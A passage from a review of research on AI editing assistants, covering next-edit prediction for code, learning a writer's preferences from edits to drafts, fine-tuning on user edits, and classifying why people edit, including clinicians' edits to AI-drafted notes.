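Some of the wrong suggestions came from guards that were too general. If a programmer replaced `x` with its square root in one function call, Blue-Pencil could offer to do the same to every variable in every function call. Refazer's guards checked only the changed code and its immediate surroundings, so the team added more context, such as which function was being called. That solved most of these problems. But if a programmer changes two variables from lists of whole numbers to lists of text, nothing in the surrounding code shows whether they want to change every list of whole numbers, so the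 team added a button for ignoring a suggestion.

The researchers also made a small prototype for Markdown, a simple format for structured text. When a user started a contact list from a page of headings by typing the first two names, the prototype filled in the other four. They tried only a handful of such tasks and didn't measure accuracy. Markdown marks headings and block quotations, but not quotations inside a sentence. A guard for Rule C in the company report could probably use the chapter heading, but a guard for the exceptions in Rule B would have much less markup to use.

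### Models that predict the next edit

Blue-Pencil can suggest only changes that the user has already made. A trained model can also suggest different edits that follow from a change. *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who adds a label for screen readers to the shared definition of a button. Each type of button in the program must then accept a label, and each page with a button must supply one, such as "Save Changes". None of these edits repeats the original one, and the wording of the labels differs from page to page. This is much more like rewriting the glossary entry in the company report than swapping "customers" for "clients".

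In the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, the model receives the original code, the recent edits as removed and added lines, and the current code. It then writes out the code as it should look after the next edit. Comparing this output with the current code shows where the predicted edit goes and what it changes.

For training, Lu and colleagues used commits, which are sets of changes that programmers save together. They kept short commits that only added lines, and used GPT-4o mini to remove those whose edits were unrelated, such as a new version number followed by a new email address. This left 3,211 examples. A commit doesn't record the order of its changes, so they assumed that people edit from top to bottom.

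They tested the models on another 210 commits and scored location separately from content. These are three of their results:

| Model | Right place | Right edit, perhaps with others | Right edit and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.0% | 68.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63.8% | 43.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained for this task | 73.8% | 52.4% | 51.4% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku often found the right place without producing the right text. Claude 4 Sonnet made the right edit more often than the others, but in about a third of those cases it also changed something else. The model trained for the task almost never made extra changes. Some of the extra edits may have been harmless, but a user would still have had to check them. All three models are now old.

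NES divides the work between two small models. One predicts where the programmer will edit next, and the other writes the edit. The programmer presses Tab to jump to the place and Tab again to accept the change. Chen and colleagues trained both models on recordings of people working in an editor, so the training data has the edits in the order people made them. The location model worked better with the last three edits than with five or more, probably because older edits often belonged to a different task.

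### Training a model to suggest nothing

Every test case in Lu and colleagues' benchmark has a next edit, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model for always suggesting one. They leave abstaining from uncertain predictions to future work. Chen and colleagues did test whether the location model avoids suggesting a jump when the programmer doesn't need one. For each of four programming languages, they used 500 cases in which the programmer's next edit was somewhere else and 500 in which the programmer stayed in the same place or stopped.

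| Location model | Found the next place | Correctly suggested no jump |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, not trained for this task | 67.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples | 72.6% | 89.4% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 75.6% | 81.6% |

Claude 4 was fairly good at finding the next place to edit but hardly ever recognized when there wasn't one. A much smaller model did far better after training. For the training examples, Chen and colleagues had a language model judge whether each recorded edit followed from the ones before it. If it didn't, they changed the correct answer to "no suggestion", even though the programmer had gone on to edit something. The small model therefore learned to make no suggestion when earlier edits gave no basis for a prediction.

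Reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, then made the model suggest jumps more often. It found more of the right places but also suggested more unnecessary jumps. The share of "no change" examples in the training data created a similar trade-off for the model that writes the edits. When that share rose from 10% to 60%, the model correctly left the code alone in 96.5% of cases instead of 89.1%, but the share of edits it got exactly right fell from 22.1% to 17.3%. Chen and colleagues settled on 20%. They also kept the reinforcement learning because, they argued, programmers move to a new place more often than they stay put. Someone proofreading a finished contract would probably prefer fewer unnecessary suggestions, even if the tool missed some places that needed changing.

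Newer and larger models still change too much. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs of AI-written code that 1,141 programmers had accepted and then edited. They gave models the original code and the programmer's first edit, and asked for the final version. On 15 problems they wrote to make errors easy to judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 out of 1 and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.69.

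Of the large general models' errors, 71% undid what the programmer had just done. In one case the programmer was starting to write a comment, and DeepSeek rewrote the code around it and deleted the comment mark. The large models changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same, compared with 1.5 for smaller models trained on the collected edits. But in 26% of their errors, the smaller models did too little, leaving the code as it was after the programmer's edit.

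Fifteen problems is a small sample, and completing a snippet differs from applying a change elsewhere. Still, the errors show that learning from an unfinished edit is risky. Of the 12 errors by the two best models, eight came when the programmer's edit had left the code incomplete. Blue-Pencil reduces this risk by ignoring versions that look half-typed.

### Looking places up instead of predicting them

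An editing tool can sometimes look up the places where a change applies instead of predicting them. Code editors come with language tools that track which variable or function each name refers to. In *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine these tools with trained models in a system named TRACE. Of the 38,000 commits they analyzed, 53.6% contained at least one group of related edits that language tools could trace.

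In one example, a programmer adds a third input to a function named `renewWithCapacity`, so every call to that function now needs a third value. A programming-language tool can list those calls without including calls to `newWithCapacity`, which a model searching for similar text might include by mistake. But the tool can't supply the missing value, so a model has to write it.

TRACE also has to decide when to use a tool. In the same commit, the programmer replaces `cap` with `maxChunkSize` in one line because only that line needs a different value. The edit looks like the start of a rename, but a rename command would have changed `cap` in many other places. Similarly, when the writer changes two instances of "customers", an assistant has to decide whether the writer wants the others changed too.

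A separate model in TRACE therefore checks whether the latest edit is of a type that a tool can complete, such as a rename or a change to a function's inputs. This model had a precision of 92.45% and a recall of 94.63%, compared with a precision of only 22.01% when every tool ran after every edit.

When no tool applies, another model labels each line in the project as keep, replace or delete, and labels each gap between lines by whether something should be inserted there. Averaged over these labels, its precision was 69.61% and its recall 67.89%. A version with fewer labels had higher recall (72.68%) but lower precision (60.76%). Liu and colleagues preferred the more precise version because they think accurate suggestions help programmers more than broad coverage does.

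### How often people accept the suggestions

Liu and colleagues also simulated a programmer working through 500 commits. The simulated programmer made the first edit, requested the next one from TRACE, and accepted a suggestion if it was in the right place and matched the real edit's wording. Their introduction gives an acceptance rate of 27.71%, but their detailed results show 25.71% for the top suggestion and 28.54% when any of the top three could count. A now-old version of Cursor, a commercial code editor, reached 24.22% with its top suggestion.

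These rates understate performance in one respect, because a good edit with different wording counts as a failure. But the simulation also made the task easier by giving TRACE the programmer's own description of the commit and by making the correct edit after every step, so mistakes never built up. An assistant with only a writer's two edits to go on would have a harder job.

More than 20,000 developers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, have access to NES, which responds in under 250 milliseconds. From this deployment, Chen and colleagues report "effective" acceptance rates of 51.55% for jumps and 43.44% for edits. They multiplied the raw rates by 1.84, the average number of lines in an accepted suggestion, to compare NES with tools that make fewer but larger suggestions. A rate calculated this way could exceed 100%. Dividing by 1.84 shows that developers accepted about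 28% of suggested jumps and 24% of suggested edits.

Acceptance rate differs from precision because developers can ignore a good suggestion when they are busy with something else, and they can accept a bad one. A filter that hides weak suggestions would also raise the rate, even if the model was no better.

Liu and colleagues gave 24 computer science students three editing tasks to compare TRACE with Cursor and an older research tool. On a task with eight edits across five files, students took 3.7 minutes on average with TRACE and 16.1 with Cursor. On a task with five edits in a single file, Cursor was faster, at 3.5 minutes against 4.9 with TRACE. With all three tools, more than 92% of the students came to trust the suggestions too much after a few correct predictions in the warm-up. They then became less careful about what they accepted, and some accepted bad suggestions.

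### Why code is easier than prose

The students in that study at least knew something was wrong, because their code failed its tests. A test runs the program and checks the result. It doesn't always show which edit caused the problem, and the students spent a long time rechecking their earlier decisions.

A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, catches other mistakes by rejecting code that breaks the rules of the programming language. If someone adds an input to `renewWithCapacity` and forgets to update one of its calls, the compiler will report that call.

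Neither check catches everything. In Miltner and colleagues' example, the two lines without the filter would have compiled, and the program would have kept using invalid attributes. Lu and colleagues could not run the code in their real-world data, and neither could Liang and colleagues, so both teams had to judge a prediction largely by how closely it matched what the programmer wrote.

Prose has nothing that does the same job. If an assistant overlooks "customers" in one chapter, or changes it inside a quotation, the sentence is still good English. A spelling checker would have flagged "Nookd", but not "clients", which is a correctly spelled word. The writer can search for any remaining uses of "customers", but five of them should stay if Rule B is right. Searching for the word would also miss "anyone who buys from us" in the glossary.

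The right places are also harder to look up in prose. A code editor can tell apart two variables named `cap` because the language has rules about which one a name refers to. A word processor keeps no record of which people the writer meant by "customers" in a given sentence. It does track a few things, such as automatic cross-references, so it can correct "see Section 4" when Section 4 becomes Section 5. If the writer typed that reference by hand, it will stay wrong until someone corrects it.

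## How do language models learn a writer's preferences from edits?

An assistant can repeat a word swap by searching the text, but it needs some record of the writer's preferences to draft a new chapter that follows them.

Gao and colleagues keep that record as a preference description, a short statement in ordinary language such as "formal, no slang". In each round of their setting, PRELUDE, the user asks for a text, the assistant drafts it, and the user edits the draft before using it. The assistant tries to keep the total editing across rounds low, measured by edit distance, which is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the user's version. Keeping a description takes much less computation than retraining a model for every user, and the user can read and correct it.

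### From an edit to a stored preference

CIPHER is their algorithm for this setting. Suppose the writer of the company report has already edited several of the assistant's drafts and now asks for an email to a law firm. CIPHER would go through these steps:

1. It turns the notes for the email into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar lists, and finds the earlier documents closest to it (one or five in the tests).
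2. It takes the preference descriptions stored with those documents and has a language model merge them into one short phrase, such as "formal and brief".
3. It writes the draft with that phrase in the prompt.
4. It compares the draft with the writer's edited version. If the writer changed almost nothing, CIPHER assumes the phrase was right and keeps it. Otherwise it asks the model what the edits suggest about the writer's taste.
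5. It stores the resulting description with the list of numbers, ready for the next request.

CIPHER's search for similar documents determines where a preference applies, much as a guard does in Blue-Pencil. But a guard may match nothing, while CIPHER always retrieves the nearest documents, however different they are from the new one. If the writer's first five requests were all for legal summaries, CIPHER would apply the style preferences learned from those summaries to a birthday message.

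The prompt in step 4 also limits the model to naming preferences that are "widely used". This again favors common rules, and it probably steers the model away from preferences peculiar to one writer.

### The test with a simulated user

The 2024 test used GPT-4, now a very old model, as both the assistant and the simulated user. To simulate the user, GPT-4 was prompted to edit text as a person with a given preference would. It was first asked whether a draft suited that preference, and edited the draft only if the answer was no. Without that question, GPT-4 edited every draft, including those that already suited the preference.

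The assistant had two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. The user's preference depended on where the document came from. The user wanted news articles summarized as playful stories for young children, encyclopedia pages as bullet points, and movie reviews as questions and answers. The summary task had five such sources and the email task had four, and the assistant had to work out the kind of document from the text alone.

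| Method | Total edit distance, summaries | Total edit distance, emails |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| One preference for everything, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |

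(CIPHER and the method with past edits each came in several versions, and the table gives the best one for each task.)

Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that knew the writer's true preference would still have needed far less editing. CIPHER achieved a little over a third of that assistant's reduction for summaries and more than three quarters of it for emails.

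### One preference for every document

The methods that learned a single preference for all documents produced summaries that needed more editing than those from an assistant that had learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a learned preference pushes the draft further towards one style than the model's default would, so the user has more to undo when the style is wrong. For example, a summary written as a fairy tale is harder to turn into bullet points than a plain one.

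The figure of 65,218 is uncertain because the three runs behind it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17,466. The method that relearned its preference from all past edits varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2,210, but it still required 20% more editing than no learning.

Both methods reduced the editing of emails, by 14% and 21%. The email preferences had more in common with one another and were closer to how a language model writes by default. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) had a model rate texts from PRELUDE against the true preferences, on a scale from −2 to 2. With no learning, the summaries averaged −0.74 and the emails 0.86. Applying one preference to everything does little harm when the default is already nearly right and everyone wants roughly the same thing.

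When a writer's tastes differ between kinds of document, applying one preference to all of them is overgeneralization, just as applying a rule too widely would be. Later benchmarks count these misapplied preferences directly, whereas in PRELUDE they show up only as extra editing.

### Did CIPHER learn the right preferences?

Gao and colleagues counted a description as accurate if it was closer in meaning to the true preference for that kind of document than to the preference for any other kind. The four versions of CIPHER were accurate 48% to 57% of the time for summaries (guessing would give 20%) and 36% to 49% of the time for emails (guessing would give 25%). The methods with a single preference were barely more accurate than guessing on both tasks.

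Oddly, the version that saved the most editing on emails also had the lowest accuracy of the four. For emails, only about 26% of the earlier documents CIPHER looked up were of the right kind, which is close to chance, compared with 66% to 82% for summaries. Telling the contexts apart therefore probably contributed little to the large gain on emails, and it isn't clear why CIPHER did so much better there than the methods that used a single preference.

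The accuracy measure is doubtful. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran the email task, an assistant with no preference description scored 25% and their method scored 1%, although their method's emails fitted the true preferences better.

The researchers also read through CIPHER's failures on summaries and found that the model had most often misread the edits. It often missed that the user wanted short sentences or had rewritten a text to address the reader as "you". More detail was lost when stored descriptions were merged. If some mentioned a "second-person narrative" and others just a "narrative", the merged phrase often left out the second person.

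Only a small test on summaries involved people. Seven evaluators from the researchers' personal network compared 15 pairs, and in 73.3% of them the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one written with past edits in the prompt. Against summaries written with the true preference, CIPHER's won about a quarter of the time. Three people then edited a mix of 20 summaries, leaving unchanged 60% of CIPHER's and 76.7% of those written with the true preference. These results suggest that the ranking holds for human readers. But the researchers told participants which style to prefer, so the test is weak evidence of how well CIPHER would learn a taste that nobody had written down.

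### Checking a preference against other samples

CIPHER infers each description of a user's preferences from a single edit and never tests it. PROSE, a method from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, adds two kinds of test. It also learns from texts the user wrote independently, so the assistant's drafts can't influence them.

PROSE begins by using its current description of the user's style to write its own version of the user's text. It compares the two versions, revises the description, and tries again, up to five times. In one example, the user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet. The description soon listed hashtags, emojis and capital letters for emphasis, and the number of emojis it specified kept changing. After five attempts, it still hadn't mentioned tweets. The researchers often saw models list several features of a format without naming the format.

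PROSE then splits the description into components, such as "use emojis" and "be concise". A language model rates how well each of the user's earlier samples supports each component, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to 2 (strongly confirms). PROSE drops any component whose average rating falls below a threshold between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the model. This check removed "include personal details about characters", which fitted one article but had nothing to do with the user's style. It could also remove useful information about a preference. One user wanted rhetorical questions, but PROSE had written "use rhetorical questions sparingly", and the check removed that component because the user asked them often.

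The check improved the results only slightly. On a scale where an assistant with no preference scores 0 and one that knows the true preference scores 100, it added 1.5 points to the quality of the descriptions and 1.7 to that of the texts. Comparing and revising added 14.8 points to the quality of the texts. Most of the dropped components had been harmless, because they either described what the model would do anyway or didn't apply to the next text.

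The check might look more useful in a stricter test. Each simulated user had one fixed preference for each kind of document and always followed it. Real writers also make edits that suit only the current document, and the check ought to catch those.

PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER overall, but only 12 points higher than a version of CIPHER that used PROSE's prompts, so about 21 of the 33 points came from better-written prompts. Putting the user's samples in the prompt without a description did better than PROSE on average across four models, though it needed about ten times as much prompt text. Combining PROSE with the samples worked best. In a comparison by 16 people, the combination beat the samples alone 69.4% of the time and CIPHER 91.8% of the time.

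Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also criticize edit distance as a measure. They asked a model for two haiku and one plain sentence about hot dogs. The two haiku were 17 edits apart, but one was only 16 edits from the plain sentence. A user who wanted a haiku would have been happy with either haiku but would have had to rewrite the plain sentence.

### Three ways to train on one edit

A company with many edited drafts could also retrain the model on them. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that each edit can then be used in three ways. Suppose the assistant writes "Our customers can get in touch by phone" and the writer changes it to "Our clients can contact us by phone".

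The edited sentence can be a model answer. Training then makes the edited text as probable as possible:

maximize the average of log P(edited text).

Here P is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, given the user's request. This works well if users change everything they want changed. If the writer changes only "customers" and leaves "get in touch", the model learns to write "get in touch". Misra and colleagues prove a two-part limit on the error. More data shrinks one part, but the other depends on how far the original model is from ideal and how rarely users edit all the way to the ideal text.

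The pair of sentences can also be a preference. The writer evidently liked the second better than the first, even if neither is perfect. With P₀ for the probabilities before training, the objective is

maximize the average of log σ(β × [log(P(edited) / P₀(edited)) − log(P(draft) / P₀(draft))]).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting chosen in advance. Training raises the probability of the edited text relative to the draft. It can use unfinished edits, but it needs drafts that cover enough of what the model might write. It also assumes that users are more likely to change a text towards the ideal than away from it.

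The amount of editing is a cost. In words, the edit distance here is 4, since "customers" becomes "clients" and the three words "get in touch" become the two words "contact us". A second model can learn to predict this cost for any draft, and training then looks for drafts that would need little editing:

minimize the average of predicted cost + β × log(P(draft) / P₀(draft)).

The last term keeps the model from moving too far from where it started, because the predictions may be badly wrong for drafts unlike any that users have edited. The cautious version that Misra and colleagues analyze assumes the highest cost consistent with the data. They didn't run this version because that cost is impractical to compute.

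They tried the other two objectives, separately and combined, on a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The training data covered PRELUDE's two tasks, with 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of simulated user. A thorough user edited for every part of its preference, while a partial user edited for only some parts, picked at random.

They also tested a method that switches between the three trained models. It begins by using each once. After that, in round t, it picks the model with the lowest value of

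average edit cost so far − α × √(log t / number of times used).

The subtracted part is larger for models the method has rarely used, so the method keeps retrying each model. The setting α controls how readily it retries them.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
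| Edits as model answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

These figures are edit distances divided by the length of the draft, averaged over 200 test rounds, so lower is better. The column headings show who made the training edits. A thorough user did all the editing in the tests.

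Training on partially edited summaries as model answers barely helped, as the theory predicts. Training on preferences worked better with partial edits, but with thorough edits it produced summaries that needed more work than those produced with no training at all. Models trained on preferences, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

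Switching wasn't the best method in any column of the table, but it was never far behind. Its largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159, against 0.161 for the combined objective, which is a tie given how much the runs varied. Switching's lead looks clearer in the table's averages, so the researchers presumably compared the methods run by run. When a different language model played the user in the tests, the shortfalls were 0.086 for switching and 0.096 for the combined objective. Switching is a reasonable precaution for a company that doesn't know how thoroughly its users edit.

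*Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) trained small models on 414 paragraphs from one author's scientific papers, each paired with AI paraphrases of it. This is a more realistic amount of data for one writer than 10,000 edited drafts. The models learned to turn AI prose back into something plainer. But a classifier trained to recognize the author gave their output a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the author's, and features such as sentence length and punctuation hardly moved towards the author's habits. The study covers only one author and models of at most 7 billion parameters, but it suggests that removing the marks of AI writing is easier than recovering a person's style.

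### What happened when people did the editing

The main results for CIPHER, PROSE and the training methods came from simulated users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both simulated and real users. Participants revised AI summaries of Wikipedia articles for a given audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One version of the assistant did not learn from edits, another had up to five of the user's past edits in its prompt, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences. All three versions and the simulated users used GPT-4o.

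In the simulation, both learning methods beat the baseline after one edit and then stopped improving. With people, using past edits led to no significant improvement between the first summary and the tenth. Using the running list did, but that group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to have mostly deleted sentences. That assistant was also slower to respond, and the researchers suspect that this made the more demanding participants give up and tired the rest. They concluded that neither method was worth the extra computation.

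The running list shows that a model can easily miss the reason for an edit. One participant, writing for children, cut a summary of an AI note-taking tool down to two sentences. From this the model inferred 11 preferences, including a "straightforward and factual tone" and a lack of imagery, although the participant's instructions were to make the text exciting and fun. In another case the model noted that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but its later summaries were no shorter. It had not recorded the old or new length, so it had no target.

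This study is weak evidence that such methods fail with people. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30 across three groups. The conclusions were the same with those 16 included, but the groups were still small. The methods it tested were also simpler than CIPHER and did not search for similar documents.

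The study is better evidence about simulated users than about real writers. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), while people's averaged 88. The model rewrote more heavily than people did, in a more consistent style and without tiring. These differences make a preference easier to infer, so CIPHER's 31% and 73% reductions in editing are probably larger than a real writer would see. Comparisons between methods may be more reliable, though here the simulation gave the wrong answer even on whether including past edits in the prompt would help.

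Simulated users have shown similar problems in tests of AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users gave more positive feedback, and more capable models did not reliably simulate people better. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated how often agents succeeded with people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Neither study involved editing, but they suggest that replacing GPT-4 with a newer model would not be enough to fix PRELUDE's simulated user.

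Assistants can learn preferences from real people. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 participants solved problems over three sessions with an assistant that remembered their preferences. By the third session, their conversations took 6 turns in one version of the study and 4 in another, compared with 10 and 8 without the memory. But participants found the memory less helpful when the tasks were of different kinds, and less effective than restating their preferences. And the assistant was learning from what people said in conversation, which is usually clearer than an edit.

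### The draft influences the edit

Even a perfect reading of the edits might not show what the writer would have written alone. People who start from a draft tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe a simulated user who wanted a text about hot dogs for young children. The assistant had wrongly guessed that the user liked questions and answers. The user made the wording childlike but kept the questions, although the model simulating the user included none when it wrote the text from scratch. An assistant learning from that edit would conclude that its guess had been right.

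In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 participants to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own writing. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, as measured by a model that recognizes authors, but the results were still closer to the AI's style than to the participants' unaided writing. The participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did.

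Heavy editing doesn't necessarily remove an AI's influence on a text. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people made about 300 small edits to each scientific abstract, but the measured differences between AI-written and human-written abstracts remained.

Many people hardly edit AI drafts. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to edit AI paragraphs until the text reflected their political opinions (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*). Participants changed the paragraphs only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. Many were presumably content, since they preferred the AI paragraph to the one they had written in 63% of cases. But participants also objected to AI making their views seem more extreme, which these paragraphs did. An unchanged draft is therefore weak evidence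 that the writer wanted every feature of it.

Light editing can also simply reflect the qualities of the text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers' edits to AI-written abstracts were about 63 characters smaller on average than their edits to human-written ones. Most of the difference came from features of the texts, such as readability.

CIPHER can't distinguish a satisfied writer from one who is tired or anchored to the draft. When the writer changes almost nothing, it stores the preference description it used as if the writer had confirmed it, and may reuse it for the next similar document. A wrong guess that the writer tolerates can therefore last a long time. Learning to imitate the edited text has a related weakness, because that text began as a model's draft.

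Asking people to write from scratch, as PROSE does, avoids this but gives them work the assistant was supposed to save them. If the writer of the company report wrote the existing chapters themselves, the assistant could check a preference it inferred from edits to its drafts against those chapters before relying on it.

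## Which edits should not become rules?

The writer of the company report will make many edits that an assistant should not extend the way it would extend "clients". How far an edit should reach depends on why the writer made it. Five edits to one chapter might have five different reasons:

| Edit | Reason | Where it should reach |
|---|---|---|
| The founding year changes from 1987 to 1978 | Factual correction | Every mention of that year, and anything worked out from it |
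| "We expect to renew the Harlow contract" becomes "We have lost the Harlow contract" | Private knowledge, from a phone call that morning | Other passages about that contract |
| The writer cuts a sentence so that the chapter fits on 12 pages | One-off adjustment | Nowhere |
| "in order to" becomes "to" | Personal taste | The writer's own text, but not a colleague's chapter |
| "customers" becomes "clients" | House convention | Everyone's text, except quotations and official names |

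The text before and after an edit often doesn't show why the writer made it. If the writer deletes "Our Leeds office opens in May", the sentence may have been wrong, confidential, too long for the page or too dull to keep. If it was wrong or confidential, the assistant should look for other mentions of the opening. If it was too long, the assistant should do nothing more, and if it was dull, the assistant should perhaps suggest cutting similar details.

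### How reliably can anyone label the reason?

Researchers call the goal behind an edit its edit intention. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys 24 sets of categories for these intentions, mostly designed for Wikipedia, student essays or academic papers. A common scheme first separates edits that change the meaning from those that don't. Edits that keep the meaning either correct grammar and spelling or change formatting, while the others may add information, correct or verify a fact, or simplify the text.

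These categories describe an edit's purpose, which is not quite the same as how widely it should be applied. Cutting a sentence to save space and cutting one because the writer hates padding both count as simplification, but only the second is evidence of how the writer would want the next chapter edited. Lan and colleagues also point out that most research gives each edit a single intention, although real edits can have several.

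People label edits consistently when the category describes something visible. *WikiSTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) had four annotators label changes to the science in Wikipedia articles. On the 104 edits that all four labeled, their agreement averaged 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.7 for judging whether an edit changed the article's "scientific narrative".

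GPT-5.4 also scored lower on identifying changes of narrative. Its F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally, was 0.61 for these edits and 0.89 for new links between articles. The annotators scored 0.72 and 0.97 when compared with one another. The model tended to apply the narrative label too widely, often to edits that only clarified a point.

The classifier reported in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) was weakest on style edits, with an F1 of 0.13 compared with 0.8 for fluency edits. This was largely because the training data had so few style edits. An assistant has to recognize style edits to learn a writer's taste.

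### One edit or several?

An assistant also has to decide where one edit ends and the next begins. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinicians' edits to AI-written notes, defines an atomic edit as the smallest change due to a single intent. If a writer changes "Customers should get in touch in order to renew" to "Clients should contact us to renew", they have probably made three atomic edits: one to follow a house convention ("Clients"), one to make the tone more formal ("contact us") and one to remove "in order to", which they dislike.

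The opposite mistake is to split one edit into several. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (Tian, Potter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writer changing "in a week" to "in a few weeks". Software may record this as an inserted word and a replaced word, though the writer made one change to the timing.

One study tested how well models can group neighboring edit operations, using 113 student essays and their revisions. Experts judged 4,344 pairs of these operations. A simple rule that joined changes with no unchanged text between them scored 0.825 out of 1, and GPT-5.5 never beat it, with or without examples in the prompt. A smaller model trained for the task reached 0.859. The simple rule fails when a word in the middle of a change stays the same, as when a student turned "miss them more than anything" into "wish I had more time with them".

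### What clinicians know and the model doesn't

Jeong and colleagues began with real records from an AI tool that drafts notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. The records cover 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties across the United States. The researchers used them, along with earlier studies, to sort atomic edits along three axes:

- Clinical edits change the medical content. They correct an error, fill in an omission, cut inessential detail, make the wording more specific or change how certain a statement sounds. Non-clinical edits change only things like layout and abbreviations.
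- A clinical edit is grounded if the material the model had supports it, and ungrounded if it doesn't.
- Global edits are ones that most clinicians would make to the same draft. Personal edits reflect one clinician's or one group's preferences.

Ungrounded edits can be correct. A clinician might add a recent lab result to a note, or something the patient said when nothing was recording. But the model can't work out these additions from its input, so training it to reproduce the edited note risks teaching it to make up plausible details.

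Ungrounded edits are clearly common. The researchers estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one, but that figure is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 encounters and judged 80% of the flags correct (0.57 × 0.80 = 0.456). With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to a half. The calculation also leaves out notes with ungrounded edits that the model failed to flag.

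### Training on raw and filtered edits

The real records are proprietary, so the researchers ran their training experiments on a partly synthetic dataset built from 5,821 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small language models drafted summaries of the stays from the notes written before the patient left. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft, first changing the medical details to match the summary a clinician had written, then copying that summary's layout and abbreviations.

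The patients, notes and clinicians' summaries are real, but no clinician made any of the edits. Nurse practitioners looked at 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable. Together, though, the edits rewrote the drafts heavily. Drafts written by Qwen 2.5, one of the three models, grew from an average of 107 words to 305, and few busy clinicians would edit that much.

GPT-5.5 also acted as a tagger, splitting the changes into atomic edits and labeling each one on the three axes. The researchers undid the ungrounded edits and trained the models on the resulting text. These are the results for Qwen 2.5:

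| Training text | Overlap with clinician's medical terms | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits kept | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.4 |
| All ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on every edit made the summaries more like the clinicians' but also added many unsupported claims. Undoing the ungrounded edits kept 93% of the gain in overlap with the clinicians' summaries and removed most of the added unsupported claims. The researchers had taken unsupported claims out of the clinicians' summaries before measuring overlap, so a model could not score higher by guessing them.

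The other two models also became less accurate when trained on all the edits, as did models trained on the clinicians' original summaries. People writing from scratch also include information the model can't access.

Nurse practitioners found a similar pattern in a small check of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained without ungrounded edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases.

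The tagger agreed with clinicians about whether an edit was grounded only 75% to 80% of the time, depending on which model had written the draft. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, 83.5% of Qwen 2.5's claims had support in the notes, compared with 88.0%. Some edits may also look ungrounded just because the database lacks the relevant note.

### Personal edits are harder to spot

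GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases. Random guessing would have done about as well, because the researchers had picked a sample that GPT-5.5 split almost evenly between the two labels. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of the 25.

For two of the three models, undoing the personal edits as well as the ungrounded ones produced the best-supported summaries but lost some overlap with the clinicians' versions. Some of the edits labeled personal were probably useful to everyone.

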